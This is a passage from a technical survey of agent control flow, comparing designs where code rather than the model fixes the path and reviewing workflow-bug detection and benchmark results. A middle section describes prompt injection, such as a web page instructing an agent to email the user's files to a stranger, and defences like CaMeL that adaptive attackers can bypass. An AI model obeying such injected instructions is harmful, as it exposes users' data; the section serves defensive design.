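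When a step fails, the system first repeats it, then changes its settings, and only then has the model write a new plan. It cannot skip any of these responses, a rule meant to stop the model from replanning repeatedly without progress. But the time limit covers only one plan. If the system allows two replacement plans of the same size, the worst-case time for running steps sequentially rises from 22 minutes to 66, and without a cap on replacements, total run time has no limit.

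The design deliberately omits several features. A run cannot race different attempts and cancel the losers midway, because a cancelled attempt may already have made changes that need undoing. It also cannot expand a step into a new graph, return to an earlier level of a nested task, or add steps in response to a result. Wei gives "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken" as a task that does not fit, because the repair depends on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet.

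Nobody has built the system, so its benefits are untested. Wei estimates that a minimal version would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop.

### One plan for the whole run

A model can also write the path itself, as long as it does so only once. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) presents a design in which the first model call produces a plan listing the tool calls and their arguments. The plan can include rules for small adjustments, such as widening a search that returns too little. The model also states its assumptions and where the plan might fail.

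Code checks that every tool in the plan exists and that the arguments fit. It calculates a risk score to decide which adjustments to allow, then runs the plan without calling the model. It then gives the results a trust score, which falls with each failed, empty or very short result. If the score is too low, the model can repair the plan once. A last model call writes the answer.

If the original plan has $L$ steps, the repaired plan has $L^{\sharp}$ steps, and each step allows $N_{\text{rec}}$ retries, the number of tool calls is at most

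$$(L + L^{\sharp})(1 + N_{\text{rec}}).$$

A plan to fetch eight pages with two retries each makes at most 24 fetches, or 48 if the repaired plan fetches them all again. Enabe counts two model calls in an ordinary run and three in a run with a repair. This omits one extra call that the design allows if the program cannot parse the first plan, so the maximum is at least four.

The formula gives a number only after the model has written the plan, because the model chooses $L$. To know the limit before the run, the developer also has to cap the plan's length. Making few model calls also has a drawback. With no model call between the fetches, the last call has to read all eight pages at once, which is the kind of long context that LLM-as-Code avoids.

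This is model-authored control flow, and it can be wrong even when it is bounded. If the model lists only seven of the eight pages, the code fetches those seven. Every fetch succeeds, so the trust score does not fall. Enabe acknowledges that limiting execution does not make the answer correct, and recommends ordinary agent loops for fully exploratory tasks.

### Letting the model choose within limits

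Some designs let the model choose part of the path and use code to restrict its options. One commercial example is Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. In the earlier version, the model made every control decision. Salesforce explains that agents could take different routes through the same workflow and return to steps the user had already completed. The new version, generally available since February 2026, combines the model with a script.

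A compiler turns the developer's script into a graph, and a state machine runs the graph. Steps without a prompt run as ordinary code. In steps with a prompt, the model can choose among the available tools, but the script can hide a tool until a condition is true.

Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer. Code checks that the user has given both accounts and a valid amount, that the amount is within the transfer limit, and that the balance is sufficient. It sets `validation_passed` to true only if all these checks pass, and the transfer tool is then added to the model's list of tools. The accounts and the amount come from stored variables, not from the model's request. The model still asks for missing details and explains any problems to the user.

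Hiding a tool until a condition is met does not limit how often the model can call it afterwards. If the condition is still true after the transfer, the tool stays available, and Salesforce warns that the model may call the same action indefinitely. The developer has to make the condition false, for instance with a variable that records that the transfer has taken place. Salesforce is describing its own product and gives no failure rates for either version, so its account is better evidence of how the design works than of how well it performs.

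In another approach, a model writes the workflow and a program checks it before use. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) presents ARTIC, a compiler that starts from a procedure in plain English. In one example, a patient qualifies for a complex-care programme if they have a high risk score or have recently received acute care. An agent may misread this and require both. ARTIC puts the "or" into an explicit branch and gives the deciding step only the two relevant facts, leaving out the doctor's request for a different programme.

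The translation can also introduce errors because a model does it. ARTIC checks the syntax, compares small parts of the workflow with the original text, and works through invented cases using both the workflow and the text. The last two checks rely on a model and may miss a mistake. The compiled workflow can contain an ordinary `while` loop, so it still needs limits on repetition.

Conventional compilers give firmer guarantees about narrower properties. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes Scala code while the agent is running, and the compiler checks each piece as a whole before any of it runs. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of the new number. The compiler rejects the whole piece, so the balance is still 100 and the model can safely try again. Without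 this check, the subtraction would have taken effect before the error appeared, and a retry might have subtracted another 50.

The same kind of check would reject `fetch([3, 4])`, but it would accept a program that skips page 5, because that program has no type errors. The check also doesn't limit how deeply model-written code can nest calls to the model, so LACUNA has a separate, optional cap on depth.

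*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states the general principle that if a language guarantees a property for every program that passes its type checker, and all model-written code has to pass, the whole agent has that property. This works well for rules such as which files the code may read, but "Summarise every page on the list" is harder to express as a type. *Agentproof* (2026) instead automatically extracts workflow graphs from the frameworks developers use to write them, then checks the graphs against rules about their paths.

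### When a page contains instructions

Fixing the path early also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose page 5 contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. In an agent loop with access to email and files, the model may send them.

In the eight-page workflow, the model has no tools when it summarises a page, and the program goes on to page 6 once the summary passes its check. The injected sentence therefore cannot add a step, but it can still make the model write a false summary, which becomes part of the report. It could also make the model produce two badly formatted summaries in a row, which would end the run through the developer's failure exit.

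*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same distinction with an agent that emails a user's calendar to their boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a tool call, but it can completely change the body of the email.

The protection depends on when the path is fixed, not on who writes it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers agents in which a trusted planner fixes the tool calls from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted content. The planner can be a model. Enabe's design, which is meant to improve efficiency rather than security, has this protection at first but loses it if the plan needs repair. The repair prompt includes the results of earlier tool calls, so text from a web page can influence the new plan.

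A fixed path does not depend on the model recognising an attack. A simpler defence is to mark untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past this and eleven other recent defences.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, so that a security policy can block calls that would misuse the value.

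The usefulness of the tags depends on the policy. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so it allows the message. A developer would want a stricter rule where an attacker might supply the address.

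CaMeL also has limits that a better policy would not remove. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that such designs struggle when the untrusted text specifies the steps. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner cannot write the program without reading the email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, describes two further weaknesses. Untrusted text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, as with the failure exit above. The interpreter can also miss indirect dependencies. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false, then changes it to true if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips that branch and `urgent` may keep its trusted tag, even though its value depends on the email's content.

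### What a fixed procedure costs

Someone has to know the procedure well enough to write it down, but the resulting program can be short. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, the workflow for leave requests has 87 lines of code, the one for Android crashes has 290, and the one for Java memory failures has 332.

A model helped people write 53 such workflows, and more than 90% passed within five rounds of discussion. To pass, a workflow had to run, meet all its conditions on a simple test task and get a reviewer's approval, which is a fairly low bar for software that handles real incidents. The rest either needed a kind of control flow that the engine lacked or had business rules that contradicted each other. The owner had to resolve any such contradiction to write the code, whereas an agent with the same rules in its prompt might have picked one rule without telling anyone.

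Cases the procedure doesn't cover either fail or go to a person. Alibaba's crash workflow has no steps for crashes in an app's native code (the part compiled directly for the processor), so it stops and reports that it has none. That is much better than guessing, but an engineer still has to investigate. The eight-page workflow stops after three attempts if page 5 has moved to a new address. In tests on simulated science experiments, the fixed procedures also failed on tasks that required discoveries during the task, such as growing plants and studying inheritance. An ordinary agent failed on them too.

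Someone also has to update the code when a website adds a login, a bank changes its transfer limit, or a company stops using a tool. Salesforce warns that an agent with too much fixed logic becomes expensive to maintain and handles the variety of real conversations poorly. Exceptions cause much of the problem because they can occur together. Ten independent yes-or-no exceptions can produce 1,024 combinations, and a developer is unlikely to test them all.

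A developer-defined workflow is easiest to justify for work that repeats. The Android workflow handles about 800 groups of crash reports a day, so a few days spent writing and testing 290 lines of code are soon worthwhile. For a one-off task, checking an agent's result by hand may take less time than writing the program.

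## Faults in control flow written by developers

A developer who writes an agent's control flow makes decisions the model would otherwise make, and can also get them wrong. A run can fail even when each step works on its own, because the developer left two steps unconnected or because one step overwrites what another has stored. In the eight-page task, for example, a developer could run eight copies of the summary step at once and have them all save to a variable called `summaries`. If each copy replaces the variable's contents instead of adding to them, the report will cover only one of the eight pages.

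NVIDIA published a very similar program as an example for its NeMo Agent Toolkit. The program's parallel steps each summarised part of a batch and wrote to a shared list, but it had no rule for combining what they wrote. When a larger batch caused two steps to finish in the same round, either one summary overwrote the other or the program crashed. Small batches ran correctly because only one step wrote at a time. Chen and colleagues found the fault with APSIS, their tool for checking a workflow without running it, and the maintainers fixed it.

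### Six kinds of workflow bug

Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source agent frameworks. They classed 783 of them as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the steps fit together that are visible when the faulty workflow is compared with its repaired version. The other reports concerned settings, the software environment or the quality of a model's output. The six categories of workflow bug describe faults in code, whereas the MAST labels describe what agents did in recorded runs.

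| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | The developer adds a step but connects nothing to it, so it never runs |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends its verdict on a possible jailbreak as a type of message that no later step accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A step sends the run to `researcher_tool_node`, but the developer had named that step `researcher_tools` |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel workers write to one variable, and only the last result survives |
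| Unwired subflows | A workflow contains a smaller workflow but never connects the input through which the smaller one receives its answers |
| Role and interrupt violations | A manager that should only choose the next speaker in a group chat has tools of its own |

About a quarter of the bugs are visible in the graph's steps and the connections between them, such as a route to a missing step. The rest depend on how the steps behave. For example, the graph of the eight parallel summary steps is the same whether `summaries` keeps all eight results or only the last.

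### A loop that compiles

The main example in the study is a small LangGraph program, adapted here:

```
graph.add_node("research", research)
graph.add_node("analyse", analyse)
graph.add_node("verify", verify)
graph.add_edge(START, "research")
graph.add_edge("research", "analyse")
graph.add_edge("analyse", "verify")
graph.add_edge("verify", "analyse")
app = graph.compile()
```

The first three lines create the steps, each of which calls an agent. The next four set their order. A run starts with research, moves to analysis and then verification, and the last edge sends it back to analysis. The developer presumably wanted a second analysis only when verification failed, but this edge has no condition, so the run returns to `analyse` even if the verifying agent approves everything.

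LangGraph compiles the program without reporting a problem because every edge connects two steps that exist. It can't reject all cycles, since an agent that revises its work needs one. It also can't easily require every step to have an incoming edge, because a step can choose its successor while the program runs. However, LangChain's documentation for this part of LangGraph, *Graph API*, lists orphaned steps among the things that compiling checks, so the unconnected step in the table may behave differently in different versions.

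LangGraph eventually stops this loop, which Chen and colleagues describe as endless. LangChain's help page for the resulting error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, lists a two-step cycle like this one as a common cause. Since version 1.1.4 the default limit has been 10,007 rounds, which here allows about 5,000 calls to each of the two agents. At one cent per call, the run would cost about 100 dollars before ending in an error. The help page also explains how to raise the limit, but with this bug, a higher limit would only increase the cost.

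The fix is to replace the last edge with a conditional one that leads either to `analyse` or to the end. Keeping the old edge as well would not work, because LangGraph can then follow both. In NVIDIA's toolkit, which also contained this mistake, an unconditional edge and a routing function both took effect, and the run could not reach its end.

### How APSIS finds it

APSIS first translates a workflow into a graph that has the same form for every framework. It reads the object that the framework builds from the developer's code, and records the steps, the edges between them and the variables they share. It also records labels for behaviour, such as whether a step requires a certain input, what role an agent has, and whether new values for a variable are added to the old ones or replace them. Chen and colleagues wrote a translator for each of six frameworks, so the same twelve bug detectors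 work on all of them.

Each detector is one or more logical rules. Simplified, the rule for runaway loops is

$$\text{bug}(C) \;\Leftarrow\; \text{cycle}(C) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{exit}(C),$$

where $C$ is a set of steps that can all reach one another. In the LangGraph program, `analyse` leads to `verify` and `verify` leads back, so these two form a cycle. `research` doesn't belong to it, because no edge returns there. No edge leaves the cycle either, so the rule matches, and APSIS reports the two steps. The search for cycles resembles the one in IAL-Scan, but APSIS looks for many other faults too.

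The rule for lost results matches when two steps that could run at the same time write to a variable that keeps only the latest value. APSIS assumes two steps could run at the same time if neither leads to the other, as with the eight summary steps. Two steps on alternative branches also meet this definition, even though they never both run, so the rule can raise a false alarm.

### How often it is right

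The benchmark has 135 faulty workflows, each with the repaired version that the framework's maintainers accepted. APSIS flagged about 113 of the faulty ones, a recall of 84%, and about 11 of the repaired ones. Its precision, the share of flagged workflows that were faulty, was therefore 91%.

That precision depends on half of the benchmark being faulty. If only one workflow in ten had a bug and the tool's error rates stayed the same, precision would be

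$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.84}{0.1 \times 0.84 + 0.9 \times 0.08} \approx 54\%,$$

and nearly half of the warnings would be false. This is still useful for a check that takes 0.7 seconds, but a developer would have to look into each warning.

The frameworks' own checks caught none of the 135 bugs. This result probably understates how well the checks work, because developers have less reason to file a report when the framework rejects a program immediately. Three language models that reviewed the code, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows but also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired ones.

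Chen and colleagues also tried APSIS with only its structural rules, and recall fell to 50%. That is still about twice the share of bugs in the full collection that count as structural, which is roughly a quarter. The benchmark may contain a larger share of structural bugs, or a structural rule may sometimes match a workflow whose actual fault is not structural. Either way, the split into a quarter and three quarters is rough.

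In a harder test, the researchers ran the tool on more than 40 open-source projects outside the collection. It found 36 previously unreported bugs in 21 repositories, and the maintainers had fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. At least half involved shared state. In one trading program, a person's approval could resume the wrong run because several runs stored their identifiers in the same place. In a Microsoft workshop project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. The study doesn't report how many false warnings the tool gave in these projects, so it is unclear how much work it took to separate the real bugs from them.

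### What issue reports can show about frequency

Chen and colleagues gathered the reports to study workflow bugs, and their definition leaves out anything that the graph doesn't show, so 783 out of 861 doesn't mean that 91% of problems with agents are workflow bugs. The share of workflows that contain a bug is also unknown, because nobody knows how many workflows developers built without filing a report. The reports probably overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. A misspelled step name that crashes the program will probably get reported sooner than a summary that silently disappears.

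Better figures on frequency exist for business processes, where researchers have checked whole collections of process models, which are diagrams of the steps in a task such as handling a complaint. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of more than 2,000 such models in which at least 10% had errors. Among the 604 reference models from the software company SAP, the figure was 20.9%. An earlier, simpler check of the SAP models had found obvious flaws in only 5.6%, so the rate depends a good deal on the method. These diagrams are older than LLM agents and may not resemble them in difficulty, but they show that professionals often make control-flow errors when no tool checks their work.

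### Soundness

Those studies rely on a precise definition of a correct workflow, which van der Aalst set out in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (1998). A Petri net is a diagram with places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. For a workflow, the transitions are the steps, and the tokens mark how far a case has progressed. A step can run when each input place holds a token. When it runs, it takes one token from each input place and puts one into each output place.

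A workflow net has one starting place $i$ and one final place $o$, and every step must lie on a path from $i$ to $o$. The LangGraph loop fails this requirement because no path leads from `verify` to the end. A workflow net is sound if it meets three further conditions. The notation $M \to^* M'$ means that some series of steps leads from state $M$ to state $M'$, and $i$ and $o$ also stand for the states whose only token is in $i$ or $o$, respectively.

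1. Every case can finish. From any state the case can get into, some series of steps leads to the end: $i \to^* M$ implies $M \to^* o$.
2. Every case finishes properly. Once a token reaches $o$, no other token remains anywhere: if $i \to^* M$ and $M \geq o$, then $M = o$.
3. No step is dead. For every step $t$, the case can reach some state in which $t$ can run.

The eight-page workflow could write the report and check the quotations in parallel, then email the result. If the email step runs each time a branch finishes, the user gets one email too early and another later, which breaks the second condition. If the workflow runs only one branch but the email step waits for both, the run gets stuck, which breaks the first condition. APSIS found the fault of running a step too early in SurfSense, an open-source project. The step after two parallel branches ran twice because the developer had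 connected each branch to it separately instead of making it wait for both.

Van der Aalst shows that a program can efficiently check soundness for workflows built from ordinary choices and parallel branches. But if a workflow can cancel part of a run, soundness becomes undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every such workflow. This is another reason to forbid cancelling steps midway, as Wei's fixed graphs do. Researchers still use the same three conditions, for example in *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026).

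### When a model chooses the branch

The method that van der Aalst describes in *Workflow Verification* requires a workflow to be sound whichever way each decision goes. It ignores the data behind the decision, because no checker can predict, for example, whether a manager will accept an insurance claim. This suits language models well. If a model has to answer either "write the report" or "fetch more pages", the checker follows both branches without using any information about the model, so it can't detect whether the model tends to choose the wrong one.

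Branching on an answer only works if the possible answers are known. In a business process the designer lists them, but an agent workflow may use the model's text as the name of the next step, and the model can produce a name that matches no step. Developers can handle this by accepting only names from a fixed list and deciding what happens to any other reply.

Loops are harder to handle because the first condition guarantees that a run can always still reach the end, not that it will. Van der Aalst therefore assumes strong fairness, which rules out endless runs in which a way out keeps becoming available but is never taken. He argues that this assumption is reasonable for business processes because the people and applications that make the choices "should not introduce an infinite loop".

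A model may well keep a sound loop from ending. If an agent's chance of stopping on turn $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, its loop can be sound because the exit is open on every turn, but half of its runs never end. A sound workflow therefore still needs a limit wherever a model controls the exit from a loop. In one of the 36 new bugs, from the open-source project CopilotKit, a step repeats until the model sets a flag, and the loop has no limit of its own. Van der Aalst had already noted a remedy in 1998, which is to detect unfair behaviour by counting how often each task runs for a case.

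### From the model's output to the outside world

A workflow can run as designed and still send a model's mistake to a customer. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined how often developers put a safeguard in between. They analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks by connecting boxes on a screen. Their program followed the connections from each model call for up to six steps and looked for outside actions, such as sending a message or changing a database.

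| What stands between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Code, such as a condition or a parser, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing that the program detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The program found no outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The program could not trace the model call | 372 | 6.20% |

A workflow needed only one approval on one path to count in the first row, so a person may not approve everything in those 167 workflows. Having code in between can also be weak protection, since a parser that only extracts the text of an email before sending it falls into the second row. However, the program recognised approvals only from explicit labels, so it may have missed some. Many public templates are tutorials, and companies may add approvals before using them. Some outside actions, like posting a summary to one's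 own chat channel, hardly need approval.

A missing approval is a fault only if a rule requires one. APSIS can detect an approval step that comes before any agent has produced something to approve, but it can detect that a payment above 5,000 dollars lacks a manager's required consent only if someone has written that requirement down.

The same n8n workflows show how developers' settings can produce a malformed path. Only 1,829 of the 6,003 workflows used any of the platform's error-handling settings, and Tang and colleagues could connect these settings to a model's output in 684. The most common settings let a workflow continue after an error, try again, or pass on an empty result. Steps that stop the run and report an error made up about 2% of the total. If page 5 fails to load and the workflow continues, the user gets a report based on seven summaries, just as if a model had skipped the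 page.

### Finding the fault before the run

A developer can look for any of these wiring faults before the first run, because the graph already exists. In an ordinary agent loop, a checker has much less to examine. A tool like IAL-Scan can look for a missing bound, but it can't check the path that skips page 5 in advance, because that path doesn't exist until the model produces it.

A developer's control-flow fault is worse than a model's mistake in one respect, which is how consistently it occurs. If a developer leaves page 5 off the list, every run skips it, whereas a model might skip it in one run out of 100. But this consistency also makes the fault easy to reproduce, and the repair lasts.

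## What happens when control moves from the model to code

A fair test changes only whether the model or code makes the control decisions. The model, task, tools, budget, prompts and knowledge of the task all have to stay the same. Few studies come close to this, because a team that builds a workflow usually improves the tools or the instructions at the same time.

Any of these other differences can matter more than control. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on 50 programming problems from 20% to 82% just by using a program to tune its prompts. A researcher who tuned a workflow's prompts but not the agent's could easily mistake a gain like that for an effect of control.

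Budgets are hard to match too. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that two systems with the same running time may use very different amounts of computing, tokens and human attention. It also recommends leaving ordinary features such as caching on in the older system, so that the new one doesn't win just because those features were turned off.

Task knowledge is the hardest factor to equalise in a comparison between control by code and control by the model. A developer has to know a procedure to write it as code, but an agent given only the goal doesn't have that knowledge. The agent should at least get the same procedure in its prompt.

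### One translator under two kinds of control

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, come closest to this standard. Their system, ATLAS, translates COBOL programs into Python. COBOL is a decades-old language that many banks and governments still depend on. They used a public test suite whose programs average about 1,200 lines and include tests with known results.

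In one version of ATLAS, code runs the same stages every time. The model only writes the Python translation, which the code then saves, validates and tests, with a limited number of retries. In the other version, the model chooses among six tools, decides how to respond when a test fails, and decides when to stop. Both versions use the same models, settings, tools and prompts.

Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times and calculated four figures. Accuracy is the average share of tests that a translation passes. Full success is the share of runs whose translation passes every test without crashing. The other two measure how accurate the worst runs are, using the 5th percentile of accuracy over repeated runs and the average accuracy of the worst tenth.

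| Model | Control | Accuracy | Full success | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

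With all three models, code control gave slightly better accuracy and better worst runs, while model control produced more translations that passed everything. Both can be true because the failed runs differ in how badly they fail. If a share $s$ of runs succeed fully, and the failed runs pass a share $f$ of their tests on average, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s + (1-s)\,f.$$

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this gives $f = (0.969-0.910)/0.090$, or 66%, under code control and 43% under model control. So out of 1,000 runs, code control leaves 90 failed translations that pass about two thirds of their tests, and model control leaves 63 that pass fewer than half. Code control also gives a higher $f$ for Claude (65% against 56%) and Grok (70% against 55%).

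Part of the reason may be that a model in control keeps working on a translation that nearly passes, so only the worst cases remain as failures. This alone would have raised average accuracy, but average accuracy fell slightly, so some translations must have come out worse.

A company that can only use a fully correct program would prefer model control, which produces 27 more successes per 1,000 runs. If programmers repair the failures by hand, code control may mean less work because its failures are milder.

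However, code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens overall. For the more demanding groups of programs, each successful translation took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens under model control and 400,000 to 700,000 under code control. With the same number of tokens as model control, the code version could have retried every failed translation once. Those retries would have to succeed on only 16% to 30% of the failures, depending on the model, to match the rate of full success under model control. Nobody tested this, and the pipeline may well fail again on a program it has already failed to translate.

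Accuracy differs by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and Lwin and Kumar don't state how many times they ran each program or give error margins. The results agree across all three models, which is somewhat reassuring. In their summary of test results, the passes listed under code control add up to 9,084, but they give the total as 9,006. Lwin is also affiliated with Astrio, the company that publishes ATLAS. Identical prompts may not be quite neutral, because an agent that has to plan its own work usually needs advice that a fixed pipeline doesn't.

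### Travel plans with the rules in code

The gap is much larger in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, which tested Alibaba's Source Code Agent on TravelPlanner. Each task in this benchmark asks for an itinerary that meets the user's demands, such as a budget, and obeys common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the Source Code Agent met all these requirements in 35.56% of tasks. The best competitor using the same model, ATLAS, is listed at 18.00%. This ATLAS is a travel planner from Google, described in *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), not the COBOL translator.

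The two scores probably come from different tasks. TravelPlanner has 180 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks. Alibaba's researchers describe their results as test results, but 35.56% matches 64 successes out of 180, and no whole number of successes out of 1,000 gives that figure, even averaged over three runs. Google's system scored 18.00% on the test tasks and 23.33% on the validation tasks, so the fair comparison is probably 64 successes against 42. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Source Code Agent scored 40.00%, which could come from either set. ATLAS scored 35.00% on the test tasks and 44.44% on the validation tasks with the same model, so it may have done better than the Source Code Agent.

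ATLAS also puts some control in code, which passes each plan to a checking agent up to three times and allows up to ten further rounds of searching. In a plain ReAct agent, where the model makes every control decision, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 11.67% on the validation tasks.

Alibaba's researchers also report that their system broke common-sense rules only 11 times in 1,000 tasks, against 275 times for ATLAS. These counts can't be right as described. Only 54.44% of the Source Code Agent's plans obeyed all the common-sense rules, so at least 82 of 180 plans, or about 456 per 1,000, broke one. The ATLAS count has the same problem, since 69% of its test plans broke at least one rule.

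The main difficulty is that experts had written the common-sense rules into the workflow. For example, the code kept a list of restaurants already used and removed them from the options before the model chose. The advantage disappears for the user's explicit demands, for which the developers had written fewer checks. The Source Code Agent met all of these demands in 38.89% of plans, the same as ATLAS on the validation tasks.

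The paper addresses this objection by giving the competing agents the same rules as text, on 100 tasks. The Source Code Agent scored 37.20, ATLAS 24.50 and ReAct 17.00. This is the right experiment, but the scores don't match their description. The paper describes them as the average share of requirements that a plan meets, but by that measure the main results would put the Source Code Agent at about 71 and ReAct, even without the extra rules, at about 62.

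Even if the numbers are sound, the comparison leaves out an agent loop that submits its finished itinerary to the same checks and lets the model decide how to fix whatever they reject. In that arrangement, code would enforce the rules without controlling the order of the steps. If that agent did equally well, the checks would explain the result, and the model could keep control of the steps.

The results by trip length are mixed evidence for the prediction that code control helps more as tasks get longer. The Source Code Agent scored 52.1% on three-day trips and 24.6% on seven-day trips, while ATLAS scored 22.3% and 7.8%. The ratio between the two scores rises from 2.3 to 3.2, but the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17. Neither trend is secure, because the ATLAS figures by trip length average about 14%, not 18%.

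The differences were smaller on two other benchmarks, where both systems used Claude Sonnet 4. In simulated science experiments, the Source Code Agent completed 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct completed 13. In simulated household chores, the Source Code Agent completed 130 of 134 and ReAct completed 122, while a version of ReAct that could make up to three attempts completed 128. On the chores, the Source Code Agent's fixed procedure took more steps than ReAct, an average of 16.8 against 14.0.

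Alibaba also reports results from daily use of its Java and Android workflows. For Java memory failures, the time from an alert to a reviewed draft report fell from about 30 minutes by hand to five, and engineers accept about 60% of the drafts unchanged. For Android crashes, it fell from about four hours by hand to eight minutes, and about 85% of reports reach the right team first time. Because the comparison is with manual work, these figures are evidence that the automation is useful, but not that an agent choosing its own steps would have done worse.

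### Fifteen steps on a computer screen

Qi and colleagues tested their LLM-as-Code design on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and limited to 15 steps, succeeded in 86.8% of tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model without their workflow at 72.1%, with a limit of 100 steps.

Those two percentages don't cover the same tasks. Qi and colleagues ran only three of the benchmark's categories, while the leaderboard's overall scores must include others. One can tell from Holo3, a model that beats Claude by at most 4.1 points in any of the three categories but by 8.3 points overall, which would be impossible if the overall score were an average of those three. Comparing category by category avoids the problem:

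| Category | LLM-as-Code, 15 steps | Claude alone, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Tasks across several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100.0% | 91.7% |

The gains are still large, but the step counts are hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues never define a step, and the model can use any tool each time the workflow program calls it. If one step can contain seven clicks, then 15 steps allow 105 clicks, which is more than 100 single actions. They don't report counts of actions, tokens or model calls, which would show how much work the steps involve.

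Qi and colleagues also took the competing scores from the leaderboard instead of running those agents themselves. Other teams' entries use different prompts and ways of reading the screen, and Qi and colleagues built their agent specifically for these three categories. They don't explain how much knowledge of the applications their code contains. A useful follow-up would test Claude in an ordinary agent loop with the same tools and knowledge.

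### Taking a telecoms workflow apart

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, reports the biggest improvement. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process of more than 200 steps that turns a customer's requirements into design documents. ZTE's original system, a single agent with a long prompt, completed 50% of 120 cases without human help. The new system completed all 120 and took 159 minutes instead of 440.

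The underlying model stayed the same, but ZTE changed the control of the steps, the search for relevant documents and the evaluation all at once. These before-and-after figures therefore can't show what caused the improvement. A separate experiment, called an ablation, added the parts individually:

| System | Completed unattended | Quality of content (F1) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with a long prompt | 50% | 0.27 | 440 |
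| With checks after each step, stored state and fixed transitions | 75% | 0.33 | 250 |
| With better document search only | 60% | 0.52 | 400 |
| With both | 90% | 0.57 | 170 |
| With a longer prompt and more retries, using as much computing as both | 60% | 0.34 | 415 |

F1 combines the share of the expected content that the system produced with the share of its output that was expected. Predictably, the control structure mainly affected whether the system finished the work, and the better search mainly affected what the documents contained. The last row also suggests that spending more on the original agent doesn't bring the same benefit.

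Completion is a modest standard, because even with both parts in place, only 42% of the content the system produced matched the reference answers.

A second ablation removed parts of the full system. Completion fell from 88.3% to 65.8% without the checks and to 70.8% without the stored state. This makes it more plausible that much of the benefit comes from code keeping the records, but ZTE didn't test this directly by letting the model still choose every step while code only maintained the list of finished ones.

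The ablations warrant caution. Wang and colleagues state that the two experiments used different sets of cases, yet the three systems tested in both have identical quality scores. They also describe the completion rates as averages over 13 runs, but every rate corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 120, which would be unlikely for averages.

### More structure without a change of control

A workflow might improve results simply because it makes more model calls. Leins and colleagues tested how much the extra calls help when code determines nearly all of the sequence. They compared a single call with three fixed arrangements. In Self-Refine, the model answers, then criticises and revises its answer up to twice. In best-of-N, it writes three independent answers and a fourth call picks one. In a debate, two copies of the model each answer and revise once, and a fifth call produces the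 final answer.

None of these arrangements uses tools, and the model can affect control flow only by ending Self-Refine early if it finds nothing more to improve. The experiment therefore varies the amount of fixed structure and provides little evidence on whether the model or code should control the flow.

Leins and colleagues ran five open-weight models on 200 tasks each from programming contests, chess puzzles and mathematics competitions. They gave every arrangement the same maximum budget for tuning its prompts. Averaged over the models, the biggest gain over a tuned single call was 4.6 percentage points, for Self-Refine on programming. On chess, no arrangement was reliably better than a tuned single call, and debates were not reliably better on any of the three task types. The extra structure used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain call. Harder tasks did not benefit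 more than easy ones.

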